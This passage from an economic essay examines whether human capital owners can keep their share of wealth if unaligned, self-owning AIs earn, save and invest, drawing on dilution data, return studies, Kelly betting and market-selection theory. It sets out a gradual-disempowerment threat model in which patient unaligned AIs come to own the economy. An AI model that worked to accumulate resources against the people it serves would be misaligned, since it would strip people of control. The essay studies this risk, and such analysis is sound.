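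The main reason to expect copyable workers to earn very little is that they would compete with their own copies. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, the economist Robin Hanson discusses "ems", computer models of particular human brains that could do a person's job. Once factories can make plenty of hardware, he argues, an em's wage must fall to the cost of its hardware, plus its share of the cost of training that kind of worker, plus whatever extra it takes to get two good ems to compete for the job. Training one excellent lawyer and making a billion copies costs almost nothing per copy.

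Hanson adds that we can't tell from supply and demand whether ems would be slaves or citizens, and that slavery brings little profit when wages are close to subsistence. An investor who owns part of the hardware and energy supply would therefore lose little if AIs owned themselves, because they would spend nearly all their wages on hardware and energy. *What the Future Holds* summarises Hanson's forecast similarly: robots earn only enough to subsist, while people live well because they own land, capital and many robots.

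Other economists give different reasons why wages could be low. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Nobody would pay a worker more than it costs to do the same work by computer, and almost all income would eventually go to the owners of computing power. Restrepo is writing about human workers, but the same limit would apply to an AI that hired itself out. If it also rented its computers, it would spend almost everything it earned on rent. The research group Epoch AI, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that AI workers may at first be easier to multiply than buildings and machines. The resulting scarcity of physical capital would push wages down. Better technology might offset this for a while, but in the long run land and energy would probably be the limits.

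Wages could still stay above running costs long enough for AIs to build up significant savings. The first self-owning AIs would enter a labour market in which human workers still earned good wages, and they could save the difference until copies filled the market. Governments might restrict the creation of new AIs, perhaps to protect human jobs, which would keep existing AIs' wages high. An AI could also save far more of its income than a person does, because it has no children to support and would not spend its savings in retirement.

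Running a company may be one of the last jobs in which pay falls to the cost of computing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that prices for easily measured work will fall towards that cost, while pay will hold up for work that involves deep uncertainty. An investor may need ten years to learn whether a chief executive's strategy was wise, and without a quicker way to check that a cheaper AI is as good as a proven one, she can't easily switch. The paper calls the premium for such hard-to-measure work precarious, since a better way of measuring the work would destroy it.

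If the alignment tax, τ, is positive, competition from an aligned AI that works at cost can limit an unaligned AI's cut to τ, but only other unaligned AIs can push it lower. The cut doesn't have to reach zero for people's share to shrink slowly. If AI workers received half of everything the economy produced and spent 98% of that on hardware and energy, they would save 1% of output (φ = 1%), and people's share would halve only after 100 doublings.

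The cut might also shrink over time. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) divides production between physical capital, including chips and robots, and the thinking that directs it. Once AI can do all the thinking and software spreads easily to any hardware, hardware becomes the bottleneck. Its share of income rises towards 100%, while software's share falls towards zero, perhaps after a temporary surge. If self-owning AIs received only software's share, φ would also fall towards zero. If φ were 50% during the first doubling of total wealth and halved with each later doubling, people would permanently keep half of their original share.

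Yet Growiec and colleagues also describe a "dual human–TAI economy" (TAI means transformative AI) in which people's share gradually vanishes. The AIs respect people's property but keep their own proceeds and buy capital for themselves. People use their own capital and their own minds, perhaps with simple AI tools, and stagnate while the AI economy booms. This forecast applies to people who go on competing with the AIs. The paper doesn't specify how people save or what markets offer them, so it leaves open how they would do if they rented their capital to the AIs or bought shares in AI-run firms.

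### Millidge's leakage argument

Millidge argues that if AIs kept even a small part of the gains, people would eventually lose their position, however peaceful the transition. To capture every gain, people would have to be the only source of capital and charge each AI the most it was willing to pay. They would need to know what each AI could do with the capital, and this is hardest to know during a technological revolution.

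Feudal landlords captured nearly the whole surplus through rent because a field's yield was fairly predictable and most tenants farmed about equally well. An industrialist who wanted the same field for a factory knew what the factory could earn there, but the landlord didn't, so the industrialist could pay the market rent and keep the rest.

AIs would invest whatever they managed to keep. If 1% of the value leaks to them in one round of growth, they own part of the capital in the next round and earn a return on it while the leak continues, so the original owners' share shrinks geometrically. Millidge thinks incumbents probably capture less than half of new value today and probably did during the Industrial Revolution too. At that rate, a few generations would dilute them almost completely.

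By the halving rule, Millidge is right that any constant leak eventually takes everything, but the speed depends on the size of the leak. After ten doublings, when the economy has grown about a thousandfold, the original owners still have 93% of their starting share if the cut is 1%, but only 3% if it is 50%.

The number of doublings still to come matters too. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing capacity could grow from about 10²¹ operations a second to 10⁵⁴, or about 110 doublings. In his model, output eventually grows as fast as computing capacity. Over 110 doublings, people who started with everything would keep 93% at a cut of 0.1%, 47% at 1%, 2% at 5% and one part in two thousand at 10%. The estimate of 10⁵⁴ is very speculative, but it suggests that owners could survive a cut of 1%, though not 10%, even over an immense expansion.

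Millidge's figure of less than half is a guess about all the ways incumbents lose ground, including their failure to invest in new firms, so it isn't an estimate of φ. Much of the value that incumbents missed in the past also went to human workers, who spent most of it.

The comparison with landlords also favors passive owners more than Millidge suggests. Owners don't need to know what their capital is worth to an AI if several AIs bid for it. The winner has to pay slightly more than the second-highest bidder would, so it keeps only its advantage over that bidder. Copies of the same AI with the same information would keep almost nothing, like the tenant farmers, who were about equally good at farming. An AI that knew something the others didn't would be in the industrialist's position. Such advantages are probably most common in new industries, where Millidge also expects most of the growth.

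## Whether a diversified holding can cover the whole economy

Someone who buys shares in every company on the market today owns none of a company founded tomorrow. The third premise, that owners can buy claims on the whole economy, therefore depends on how, and at what price, they can buy into new companies. *Dilution* is the fall in existing holders' share of the economy as new firms and new shares appear.

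### An example of dilution

Suppose all the companies in the world are worth £100 and a passive owner has 1% of each. Over a year the companies earn £10 and pay it all out, so she receives 10p. Investors put the whole £10 into new companies. The founders have good ideas, and by the end of the year the new companies are worth £12. Investors hold £10 of that and the founders keep £2. All companies together are now worth £112.

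| What the passive owner does with her 10p | Her wealth | Her share of £112 |
|---|---|---|
| Spends it | £1.00 | 0.89% |
| Buys shares in the new companies | £1.10 | 0.98% |
| Buys the shares and also receives 1% of the founders' gain | £1.12 | 1.00% |

If she spends the dividend, she loses more than a tenth of her share in a single year. She can avoid most of that loss by reinvesting the dividend in the new companies, which sold shares to raise money, but not the part due to the founders' £2, which was never for sale at less than its full value.

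If every year goes the same way and the founders save their gains, an owner who reinvests will see her share of total wealth halve in about 38 years. The founders keep £2 of the £12 by which total wealth grew, so their gain acts like an operator's cut φ of one sixth. By the halving rule, the owner's share halves roughly every six doublings of total wealth.

As with operators' fees, aligned owners lose ground as a group only to the extent that the founders are unaligned AIs.

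### A century of new shares

In *Earnings Growth*, Bernstein and Arnott (2003) measured dilution by comparing the growth of dividends per share with the growth of the economy in 16 countries between 1900 and 2000. Dividends per share grew more slowly than the economy in every country. After inflation, the economies grew 2.8% a year on average while dividends per share fell 0.5%, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. The gap was 2.3 points in the seven countries that escaped heavy war damage, and 4.1 points in the nine that had to rebuild and issued many new shares to pay for it.

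They then compared the total value of listed US shares with the average share price. From the end of 1925 to the end of 2001, the total value grew about five and a half times as much as the price, so there were about five and a half shares in 2001 for every one in 1926, an increase of 2.3% a year.

Bernstein and Arnott attribute the gap mainly to new enterprises, which they say produce more than half of economic growth. They also expect fast technical change to make dilution worse. Obsolescence destroys the value of a factory "as surely as bombs and bullets", so a technological revolution could cause as much dilution in a peaceful country as a war would.

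The gap of two or three points applies to an owner who keeps the same shares forever and spends her dividends. In Bernstein and Arnott's data, the total return on shares, including dividends, averaged 5.1% a year after inflation. If she had reinvested every dividend, her holding would have grown faster than the economy in 14 of the 16 countries, at the same rate in Japan and slightly slower in Italy.

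At the average rates, her fortune would have grown about ninefold relative to the economy over the century. The income of an owner who spent every dividend would have shrunk to about 4% of its original share of the economy.

This is encouraging for passive owners. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived during that century, and an investor could keep up with them by buying shares as companies listed, without guessing which would succeed. But taxes and trading costs would have reduced her lead, and the 16 countries exclude Russia and China, where revolutions wiped out shareholders.

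Keeping up with the economy is also easier than keeping up with a determined rival. Most owners spent much of their income, so an investor who spent nothing could easily pull ahead of them. An unaligned AI that reinvested everything would have earned the same 5.1% as she did, plus whatever it gained by founding companies.

### Gains that no share covers

In *Left Behind*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2018) model an economy in which founders' gains play a central part. Inventors sell ideas for new projects to companies and bargain for a fraction η of each project's value, net of the cost of building it. The term "inventor" covers founders, early employees, executives, venture capitalists and anyone else who shares these gains, except the owners of publicly traded securities.

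Shareholders lose ground to inventors in this model even if they own part of every company, because every company has to pay for its ideas. They can't protect themselves by buying a 1% stake in every future inventor either. An inventor can't sell a claim on ideas she hasn't had yet, partly because she could back out of the deal once she had them.

Kogan and colleagues fitted the model to data on consumption, investment and share prices, and estimated η at 0.77, which would give shareholders about a quarter of the value of new projects. In the example above, the founders would keep £1.54 of their £2, and the passive owner's share would halve in about 50 years instead of 38.

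The estimate is very rough, with a standard error of 0.39, so the data barely rule out an η of zero. The paper offers some other evidence that η is high. When one company buys another, most of the gain goes to the owners of the company being sold, and venture capital firms seem to add a lot of value to startups without passing any of it on to the investors in their funds.

The effect on existing owners also depends on the kind of technology. An advance that makes workers more productive raises the value of the machines they already use, but one that comes only in new machines makes the old ones worth less and, in the model, lowers the total value of shares at first. AI could have either effect, since better software may make the chips it runs on more valuable, while a better chip makes existing ones less valuable.

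Owners can plan for obsolescence they expect. Brian Albrecht, in Economic Forces, thinks advanced AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because better hardware replaces it. Investors who also want a 3% return will buy a £100 chip only if it earns about £33 in the year. An owner who spends £30 of that on new chips keeps her holding worth £100 and has £3 left. She loses only if she treats the whole £33 as profit, or if progress is faster than investors expected when they set the price.

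Albrecht's reply to Trammell and his co-author Dwarkesh Patel treats capital owners as one group, so it does not address whether some would earn more than others.

In the model of Kogan and colleagues, anyone might become an inventor. The typical household slowly loses part of its wealth share while a lucky few gain a great deal, so households break even on average. If all the inventors were AIs that owned themselves, people would still lose wealth share to each new idea, but none of them would receive the inventors' gains.

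People would be much safer if they owned the AIs that had the ideas. Trammell and Patel expect new fortunes to stop displacing old ones once "the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital" that families can own and pass down. They see this as bad for equality, but it would be good news for someone worried about unaligned AI, since an investor could buy shares in the AIs that found companies.

Resources that nobody owns yet raise a similar problem. If a listed company claims an asteroid, its shareholders all own part of it, but if a self-owning AI claims it, everyone else's share of the world's wealth falls. This may not matter much for a long time, because by Trammell's figures only about 5% of world income goes to natural resources. But he expects their share to approach 100% if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

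### The landed aristocracy

Millidge also uses his comparison with the landed aristocracy to argue that owners of old capital tend to miss out on new kinds. Factories and railways were riskier than farmland, but they brought higher returns and could expand much faster, so industrialists who began with little soon overtook the landowners.

Millidge considers the objection that the aristocrats were simply bad investors and could have saved themselves by selling or mortgaging their land and buying into industry. He replies that it is hard for anyone to index the economy, meaning to own a share of everything in it. Most growth went to new firms, so an investor who held only established ones missed it.

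He thinks the same is true today. Nobody can buy a slice of every startup, even in Silicon Valley. A few startup accelerators come close, but outsiders struggle to invest in them, and a pension fund that tries has to go through a chain of middlemen who all take fees.

Millidge's argument is strongest on companies that don't need investors. Many industrialists borrowed a little money for one factory or mine, then used its profits to build the next. Successful websites later needed so little capital that their founders kept most of the shares. An outsider can't buy into a company like that until its owner chooses to sell.

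But the aristocrats are weak evidence about indexing. Some did move into industry. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, and the Marquess of Bute built a dock at Cardiff that opened in 1839. Both had coal to sell, so they may not be typical. Most early factories were family firms or partnerships that offered outsiders no shares. This supports Millidge's point about access, but it also means few landowners had the chance to buy a diversified holding.

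Cheap imported grain also cut aristocrats' farm rents in the late nineteenth century, governments taxed their large estates, and many families spent heavily. So we can't tell from their decline alone how much they lost by missing the new industries.

Twentieth-century share returns are a better test, because by then investors could buy into new industries on a stock market. They usually bought shares after the founders had made their fortunes, but those who reinvested still kept pace with the economy.

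AI could resemble either period. The companies that build the most advanced models have to sell shares to raise the enormous sums they need. A company run by AIs on rented computers might need as little money as a website did, and its founders could keep nearly all of its shares.

### Who earns the higher returns

Even where outsiders can buy, some owners earn much higher returns than others. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) uses the tax records of every taxpayer in Norway from 2004 to 2015. Because Norway taxed wealth, the records list what people owned as well as what they earned. Banks and other institutions reported most of the figures, and the records include private businesses, which surveys often miss.

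The average return on net worth, weighted by wealth, was 3.8% a year after inflation. People at the 90th percentile of wealth earned annual returns about 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th percentile, or 10 points higher after tax. Part of this gap comes from interest on debt, since many people near the bottom owe more than they own.

Some people also earned higher returns year after year. Observable factors such as age, wealth and exposure to risk explained about a third of the variation in returns, and adding each person's lasting tendency to earn high or low returns raised this to a half. These lasting differences had a standard deviation of about five percentage points. They appeared even in insured bank deposits, which carry no risk, and were largest in private businesses.

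Bach, Calvet and Sodini concluded in a similar study that wealthy people earn higher returns mostly because they take more risk. Fagereng and colleagues, who cite that study, agree that risk matters but find that it can't explain the whole difference. Education and having parents who earned high returns were also associated with higher returns.

A lasting gap of five percentage points in annual returns between aligned owners and an unaligned AI would erase a 99-to-1 lead in about 92 years. But the Norwegian figures describe what people actually owned, and few people own a share of the whole economy. We can therefore learn much more from them about how many people aren't passive owners in this sense than about how a passive owner would do.

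Trammell and Patel describe the same problem in the United States. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. In 2023, the richest 1% of households held 54% of household-owned shares, and the poorer half held 1%. The poorer half have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A modest house in Kansas City contributes nothing to building computers or robots, so its owner would probably miss most of the gains from automation.

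Some of the fastest-growing companies are also closed to ordinary shareholders. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of technology and ideas, which outsiders find hard to judge. A company can't explain them publicly without helping its competitors. Small investors therefore offer less for its shares than a large investor who can afford to investigate, so the company prefers to sell to the large investor.

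Small firms often grow fastest while they are still private, by taking customers from older companies. The public gets some of this growth indirectly, because listed companies can own parts of private ones, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. Trammell and Patel expect even fewer companies to list if wealth becomes very concentrated. Companies go public to reach more investors, which helps them little if a few people have nearly all the money.

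The cost of owning only listed shares depends on how much more private firms earn than listed ones. If private firms earned five percentage points more a year, someone who held only listed shares would fall behind the average owner of US companies by about one point a year. That gap would matter over a long enough time, but most of the relative wealth she lost would go to richer people.

### Whether exclusion helps AIs

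In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that inequality would grow without limit if Trammell and Patel's assumptions held, including better investment opportunities for the rich. But he expects AIs to be the ones who gain. He argues that they would earn the best returns if anyone instructed them to, and that they would end up with all capital if the law let them own it.

Mowshowitz's forecast doesn't follow from AIs' skill at investing alone, because a person could hire an equally skilled AI, or buy the same shares as the AI investors without knowing why they are good. The forecast also requires AIs to have opportunities that people can't buy into.

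Readers of Davidson's notes on gradual disempowerment argued about whether AIs would have such opportunities. One reader objected that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with AI advisers. The reader suspected this was mostly an accident of consumer-protection laws and of rules that discouraged companies from going public.

Another reader replied that these rules gave AIs no advantage, because people would find it much easier than AIs to qualify as accredited investors, whom US law allows into many private deals. The first reader answered that the few AIs with access, perhaps because they worked inside the most successful companies, could copy themselves and build on their lead. The second reader didn't see why these AIs would grow any faster than people with the same access and equally good AI help. A further comment was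 that the restrictions would concentrate power among the people allowed to invest, at the expense of other people and of AIs.

I think the reply is right about buying shares. As long as the law treats AIs no better than people, closed markets divide people from one another and don't favour AIs.

A founder, by contrast, needs no permission to invest in her own idea, and if AIs could own property, an AI founder would keep its gains in the same way. The most dangerous form of exclusion is therefore the one in the dilution example, where an AI creates something valuable and doesn't need anyone else's money.

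"Equally good AI help" also assumes that an aligned adviser chooses investments as well as an unaligned one, which may not be true. This doesn't matter in a public market, where a passive owner can buy everything and doesn't need a clever adviser. But she can't buy every private company, so her return there depends on how well her adviser chooses. If an aligned adviser chooses less well than an unaligned rival, the alignment tax τ applies again to that part of her wealth.

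The damage would be small at first. If private companies made up 19% of her investments, and a 10% tax reduced the 10% return on only that part, she would fall behind by about 0.19 percentage points a year. At that rate, a 99-to-1 lead would last about 2,400 years. If nearly every company were private, it would last about 460 years, the same as if she competed directly.

### Anthropic goes public

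Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude and one of the three companies in that exchange, has since gone public. It began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) described the offering as the largest public share offering ever. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the company raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June.

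Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its initial public offering for ordinary investors to buy at the offer price, as Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. But the offering was only about 5% of the company, so their part came to at most about 1% of the company.

Everyone else had to buy on the market. The offer price was $83, and the first trade was at $111.50, 34% higher (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Someone who bought at the opening price had lost about 13% by the close, while someone who had received shares in the offering was up 17%.

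Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expected that even savers who never choose individual shares would come to own some of Anthropic through index funds and 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many US employers offer.

Most of the company's growth before its IPO had gone to founders, employees and private investors. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, compared with $965 billion in a private funding round in May. Excluding the $81.3 billion from new shareholders, about $1.4 trillion belonged to the earlier owners, who had put in only part of it as cash. New shareholders get a share of any later growth, but they pay full price for the growth that has already happened.

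For a passive owner of the whole market, this was a small loss. By one broad measure, the world's assets were worth $532 trillion in 2016. Even if Anthropic's entire $1.4 trillion had been a pure gain to insiders, it would have diluted everyone else by about a quarter of one percent. A hundred such companies would dilute them by about a fifth. No wealth passed to unaligned AIs either, because the insiders were people and the organisations they own.

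The flotation weakens the claim that ordinary people can't invest in leading AI companies, but they still have to wait for a company to go public. They lose little by waiting a few years when the economy grows by 3% a year. If the economy doubled every year, a company that stayed private for five years could do most of its growing before they could buy shares.

### Ways to widen access

Pooling money would let small investors into more private deals. Suppose it costs £50,000 to investigate a private company properly. Someone with £10,000 to invest can't afford this, but a fund with £1 billion can do it for 0.005% of its money. Trammell and Patel suggest letting at least some banks invest their customers' savings more freely. They acknowledge that governments might then have to provide stronger deposit insurance, which would amount to a subsidy for the banks.

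Governments could also encourage companies to go public sooner. Trammell and Patel suggest loosening the rules for public companies, tightening them for private ones, or taxing the two at different rates. They mention a more extreme proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, under which governments would merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies, or even one, and regulate them like utilities.

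Trammell and Patel think AI itself could help by making a company's ideas easier to value and small savings cheaper to pool. They expect these improvements to work against the trend towards private ownership, but doubt that the gap between rich and poor investors will ever close completely. Outsiders would still gain from a smaller gap, particularly if they could buy into companies before the companies' fastest growth.

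These measures would do little about founders who don't need investors. A government could instead require every new company to give a small part of its shares to a public fund. In the dilution example, if the fund received a quarter of the founders' £2 and shared it among existing owners, a passive owner's share would take about 51 years to halve instead of 38. But founders might move to a country without the rule, and AI founders could probably move more easily than human founders.

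## Saving, risk and the survival of a wealth share

A passive owner can hold a piece of every company in the world and still lose her share of its wealth by spending too much. Her wealth grows at the market return r minus the fraction c of it that she spends:

growth of wealth = r − c

Suppose the market returns 10% a year, people spend 1% of their wealth each year, and an unaligned AI spends nothing. People's wealth then grows at 9% a year and the AI's at 10%. A 10% alignment tax produced the same gap in the two-operator model, so a 99-to-1 lead again disappears in about 460 years. If people spend 5% a year, it disappears in 92 years. People can avoid the tax by buying shares in a more productive rival, but the gap caused by their spending remains.

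An unaligned AI has to spend eventually too. One that wants to fill the desert with telescopes must at some point stop investing and build them. But the AIs that wait longest become the richest, so people have to keep up with the most patient AI rather than the average one.

### A single sacrifice and a yearly one

Christiano (2019) argued in *The strategy-stealing assumption* that an unaligned AI may gain a one-time advantage if it cares more about the long run than people do. Suppose, for example, that an AI has 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of them to long-run influence. People have the other 99% but devote only a tenth of it to the long run, because they also care about the present. People then spend 9.9% of the world's resources on long-run influence and the AI spends 1%, so the AI ends up with about 9% of that influence.

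The AI's share rises about ninefold and then levels off, because whatever people set aside grows as fast as the AI's holdings. If people instead spent nine tenths of their returns every year, their wealth would grow at 1% against the AI's 10%, and their lead would be gone in about 51 years.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about alignment, objected that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's potential value. People might decide on reflection that they should have cared far more about the long run, but by then the resources would be gone. Christiano shared some of this worry, particularly that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

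### Living costs

How much spending reduces people's share of wealth depends on whether it grows with their wealth. Suppose people start with £99 and the AI with £1, and the market returns 10% a year. If people spend 2% of their wealth each year and the AI spends nothing, the AI catches up in about 230 years.

If people spend £2 a year and never raise the amount, £20 of their wealth can pay for it forever. The other £79 grows as fast as the AI's £1, so people's share of the total falls from 99% to 98.75% in the long run.

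So people could afford to live well if they didn't want ever more as they grew richer. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that the richer people are, the larger the fraction of their income they save, all the way up the income scale. Spending therefore seems to rise more slowly than income, but it does rise.

Living off capital is harder for a person with little wealth. If she spends £20,000 a year and the market returns 10%, she needs £200,000 to live on the returns. With less than that and no wages, she has to sell some of her capital every year until it runs out. If the return were 100%, she would need only £20,000, so fast growth would help small savers, but not people who start with nothing.

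Living costs might also not stay fixed. Growing food takes land, and an owner who could cover a field with solar panels will charge a farmer whatever the panels would have earned. If land became scarce, the cost of feeding people would rise with the economy and reduce their share of wealth every year, as proportional spending does.

A thought experiment about space settlement shows how little a civilisation could lose by keeping its values while it expands. Two civilisations start to colonise distant galaxies at the same time. One wants to fill them with happy lives, and the other only wants to spread. The first can send out the same fast probes as its rival, with an extra instruction to start building a paradise once there is nothing left to claim, so it doesn't have to stop and build at every star along the way.

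That instruction would take up a tiny part of a probe's memory. If it slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. Over an unlimited distance this lag would eventually matter, but because the universe is expanding, probes can reach only galaxies within some billions of light years.

The thought experiment works because the happy civilisation puts off nearly all its spending. People alive during the expansion will want to spend something on themselves, and their share survives only if they spend little compared with what they reinvest.

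### How much risk to take

Two investors who spend the same fraction can still drift apart if they take different amounts of risk. Suppose an investor can bet any part of her wealth, again and again, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. She wins as much as she staked on heads and loses the stake on tails. If she bets a fraction f of her wealth, heads multiplies it by 1 + f and tails by 1 − f. In the long run her wealth grows at an average rate per toss of

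g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

The best f is where the slope of this curve is zero. There, 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2, and she should bet a fifth of her wealth each time. This is the *Kelly rule*, named after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. The table shows what happens to £100 over 100 tosses, of which 60 are heads.

| Fraction bet each time | Growth per toss | £100 after 60 heads and 40 tails |
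|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | £450 |
| 20% | 2.0% | £749 |
| 40% | −0.2% | £78 |
| 50% | −3.4% | £3 |

The timid investor who bets 10% makes money but falls behind the Kelly investor by about half a percentage point per toss. The bold investor who bets half her wealth is nearly ruined, even though the coin favours her. Her £100 grows to an average of almost £1.4 million across all the ways that 100 tosses could fall, but nearly all of that average comes from a few very lucky runs, and she almost certainly won't have one.

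Trammell and Patel point out that the Kelly rule is "optimal" only for someone who wants to maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth. A person who would hate to lose a fifth of her savings on one toss can reasonably bet less, but she will end up with a smaller share of the world's wealth.

The coin offers the same odds however much people bet on it, but prices in a market move when investors buy. *Relative growth optimal strategies in an asset market game* (2019) finds a strategy for such a market that gives an investor the highest growth rate of anyone. Other investors cannot drive her out of the market, and if everyone uses the strategy, their shares of total wealth stay constant. An AI that took the ideal amount of risk would therefore not gain wealth share from people who did the same.

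Sharpe's arithmetic protects a passive owner even if others take more risk than she does. Suppose all the world's companies are together worth £100 and passive owners hold £60 of them without borrowing. Cautious savers lend £30 to an unaligned AI at 2% interest. The AI adds £10 of its own and buys the remaining £40 of companies.

| | At the start | Market rises 10% | Market falls 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
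| Passive owners | £60 | £66 | £48 |
| Cautious savers | £30 | £30.60 | £30.60 |
| Unaligned AI | £10 | £13.40 | £1.40 |
| Total | £100 | £110 | £80 |

The passive owners have 60% of the total in every column. In a good year the AI gains share from the cautious savers, and in a bad year it loses most of its fortune to them. Since good years are more common than bad ones, an AI that borrowed slightly less could slowly take over the savers' share. The danger to aligned owners as a group therefore comes from members who lend their wealth instead of owning capital.

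### Which traders survive

Economists have written a lot about which traders remain in a market in the very long run. This work goes back to Milton Friedman's idea from the 1950s, now called the *market selection hypothesis*, that traders who forecast badly lose money to traders who forecast well until the good forecasters hold almost all the wealth. In this literature, a trader *vanishes* if her share of wealth shrinks towards zero, and otherwise she *survives*.

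Early results supported the Kelly rule. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if everyone saves by the same rule, the people who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with all of it (recounted in Sandroni 2000, *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*). If nobody invests that way, the best forecasters may not end up the wealthiest.

Sandroni then studied traders who choose how much to save. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) summarise his finding that if some of a group of equally patient traders have correct expectations, only they survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any economy with *complete markets*, where people can buy a contract on every possible event, as long as total output stays within fixed limits. In such economies, survival depends only on patience and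 beliefs.

Wrong beliefs cost traders money. In a simple example, a fair coin decides each year's harvest, and traders can buy contracts that pay on heads or on tails. The first trader correctly puts half her money on each. The second thinks heads has a 60% chance and puts 60% of her money there. Each head multiplies the second trader's wealth relative to the first's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After one head and one tail, her relative wealth is 0.96 of what it was, a loss of about 2% a year.

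Patience can make up for inaccurate beliefs. If the trader with the wrong belief spends 3% of her wealth each year and the accurate one spends 5%, their wealth grows at almost exactly the same rate. A patient AI with rather inaccurate beliefs could therefore keep its share of wealth when competing with well-informed people who spend two percentage points more of theirs each year.

Attitudes to risk don't matter in these theorems, which seems to contradict the Kelly rule. They don't matter because total output stays between fixed upper and lower limits. Two traders who are equally patient and equally accurate agree to split good and bad harvests between them. The cautious trader's income is steadier and the bold trader's varies more, but neither income can grow without limit or shrink toward zero.

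The result changes if the economy grows, as an economy of machine workers presumably would. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that the less risk-averse trader is then the one who survives. In the standard model, without uncertainty, a person's spending grows at the rate

(r − ρ)/γ

where ρ measures her impatience and γ how quickly extra spending loses its value to her. The same γ also measures her dislike of risk. With r at 10% and ρ at 2%, someone with a γ of 1 lets her spending grow by 8% a year, and someone with a γ of 2 by only 4%. She expects to be far richer later, so she sensibly enjoys some of the money now. An AI that values its billionth telescope as much as its first has no such reason to spend early.

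That is bad news for people, because ordinary human tastes are enough to lose the race. Nobody has to make a mistake.

Real markets are also incomplete, meaning that people can't buy insurance against every possible future. Blume and Easley show that traders with accurate beliefs can then lose their entire share of wealth. In one of their cases, over-optimistic traders push the price of an asset so high that accurate traders choose to spend their money rather than invest it. That choice is right for them at those prices, but it eventually leaves them with nothing, while the optimists keep saving and come to own the economy.

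### An index holder among better forecasters

We can't yet conclude much from this about someone who doesn't forecast at all. The older theorems compare traders two at a time, and they contained a mistake. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's conditions for a trader to vanish.

*Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) compares each trader with market prices instead. If everyone is equally patient and output stays within limits, a trader's wealth share shrinks to zero only if her beliefs are less accurate than a kind of average of everyone's beliefs, which prices roughly reflect. This test is much easier for an index holder to pass. She doesn't need to be as accurate as the most accurate AI, because she buys at prices that already contain much of the AI's information.

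Massari also studies a trader who simply adopts the market's beliefs and so buys a constant fraction of everything. Total output is constant, and the other traders disagree and take turns at being the most successful. The follower's fate then depends on his saving:

- If the others have logarithmic preferences, like a Kelly investor's, he saves at the same rate as the market and keeps his share.
- If they are more cautious than that, their disagreements lead them to save less, and he ends up with everything.
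- If they are bolder, each of them thinks the market is full of bargains and saves more to buy them. He saves less than they do and vanishes.

An unaligned AI that believed it saw bargains everywhere would probably behave like the bold traders. Even if half the bargains were imaginary, it could outgrow an index holder because it kept its money invested. The index holder can defend against this by raising her own saving to match.

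Liang and Ye (2024), in *Despite Absolute Information Advantages, All Investors Incur Welfare Loss*, model passive investors alongside two groups of active traders, one that learns from a signal about the state of the economy and one that ignores it. The passive investors never trade and consume a fixed fraction of output, so by construction they survive. The informed traders can end up worse off than the passive investors even when the signal is unbiased. This happens when there are too many informed traders, because they have few uninformed traders to profit from and their bets make everybody's income more erratic.

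Aligned owners who tried to beat the AIs at trading would be in a weaker position. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) study investment programs that learn. They measure a program's *regret*, the growth it has missed compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A program survives only if its total regret never exceeds a competitor's by more than some fixed amount.

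This is a harsh standard. Suppose a program's total shortfall after t rounds is only half of ln t. After 1,000 rounds it has lost an average of about a third of a percentage point of growth per round, which most fund managers would consider a good result. Yet its wealth relative to the competitor's has fallen to about 3% of its starting level.

The standard is just as strict for the AI, though. Easley and colleagues show that a program that starts with a list of possible models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule beats slower learners if the true model is on the list. If the true model is missing, the slower learners drive the program out of the market, even when the list includes a close approximation. An unaligned AI that is very confident in a slightly wrong theory could therefore lose its wealth to slower learners.

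Selection by accuracy is also slow when the errors are small. The trader who believed in a 60% chance of heads would lose a 99-to-1 lead in about 225 tosses. If she believed the chance was 51%, losing it would take about 23,000 tosses, because an error a tenth as large shrinks her lead about a hundredth as fast. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) calls the process "excessively slow" under realistic figures. It also finds that slight differences in patience or risk aversion can let an investor with badly wrong beliefs take over the market.

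AIs might place many more bets in a year than people do, which would speed up the losses of anyone who bets against them but not the loss from spending. A point of saving therefore matters far more to an index holder than a point of forecasting skill.

### Who inherits an automated economy

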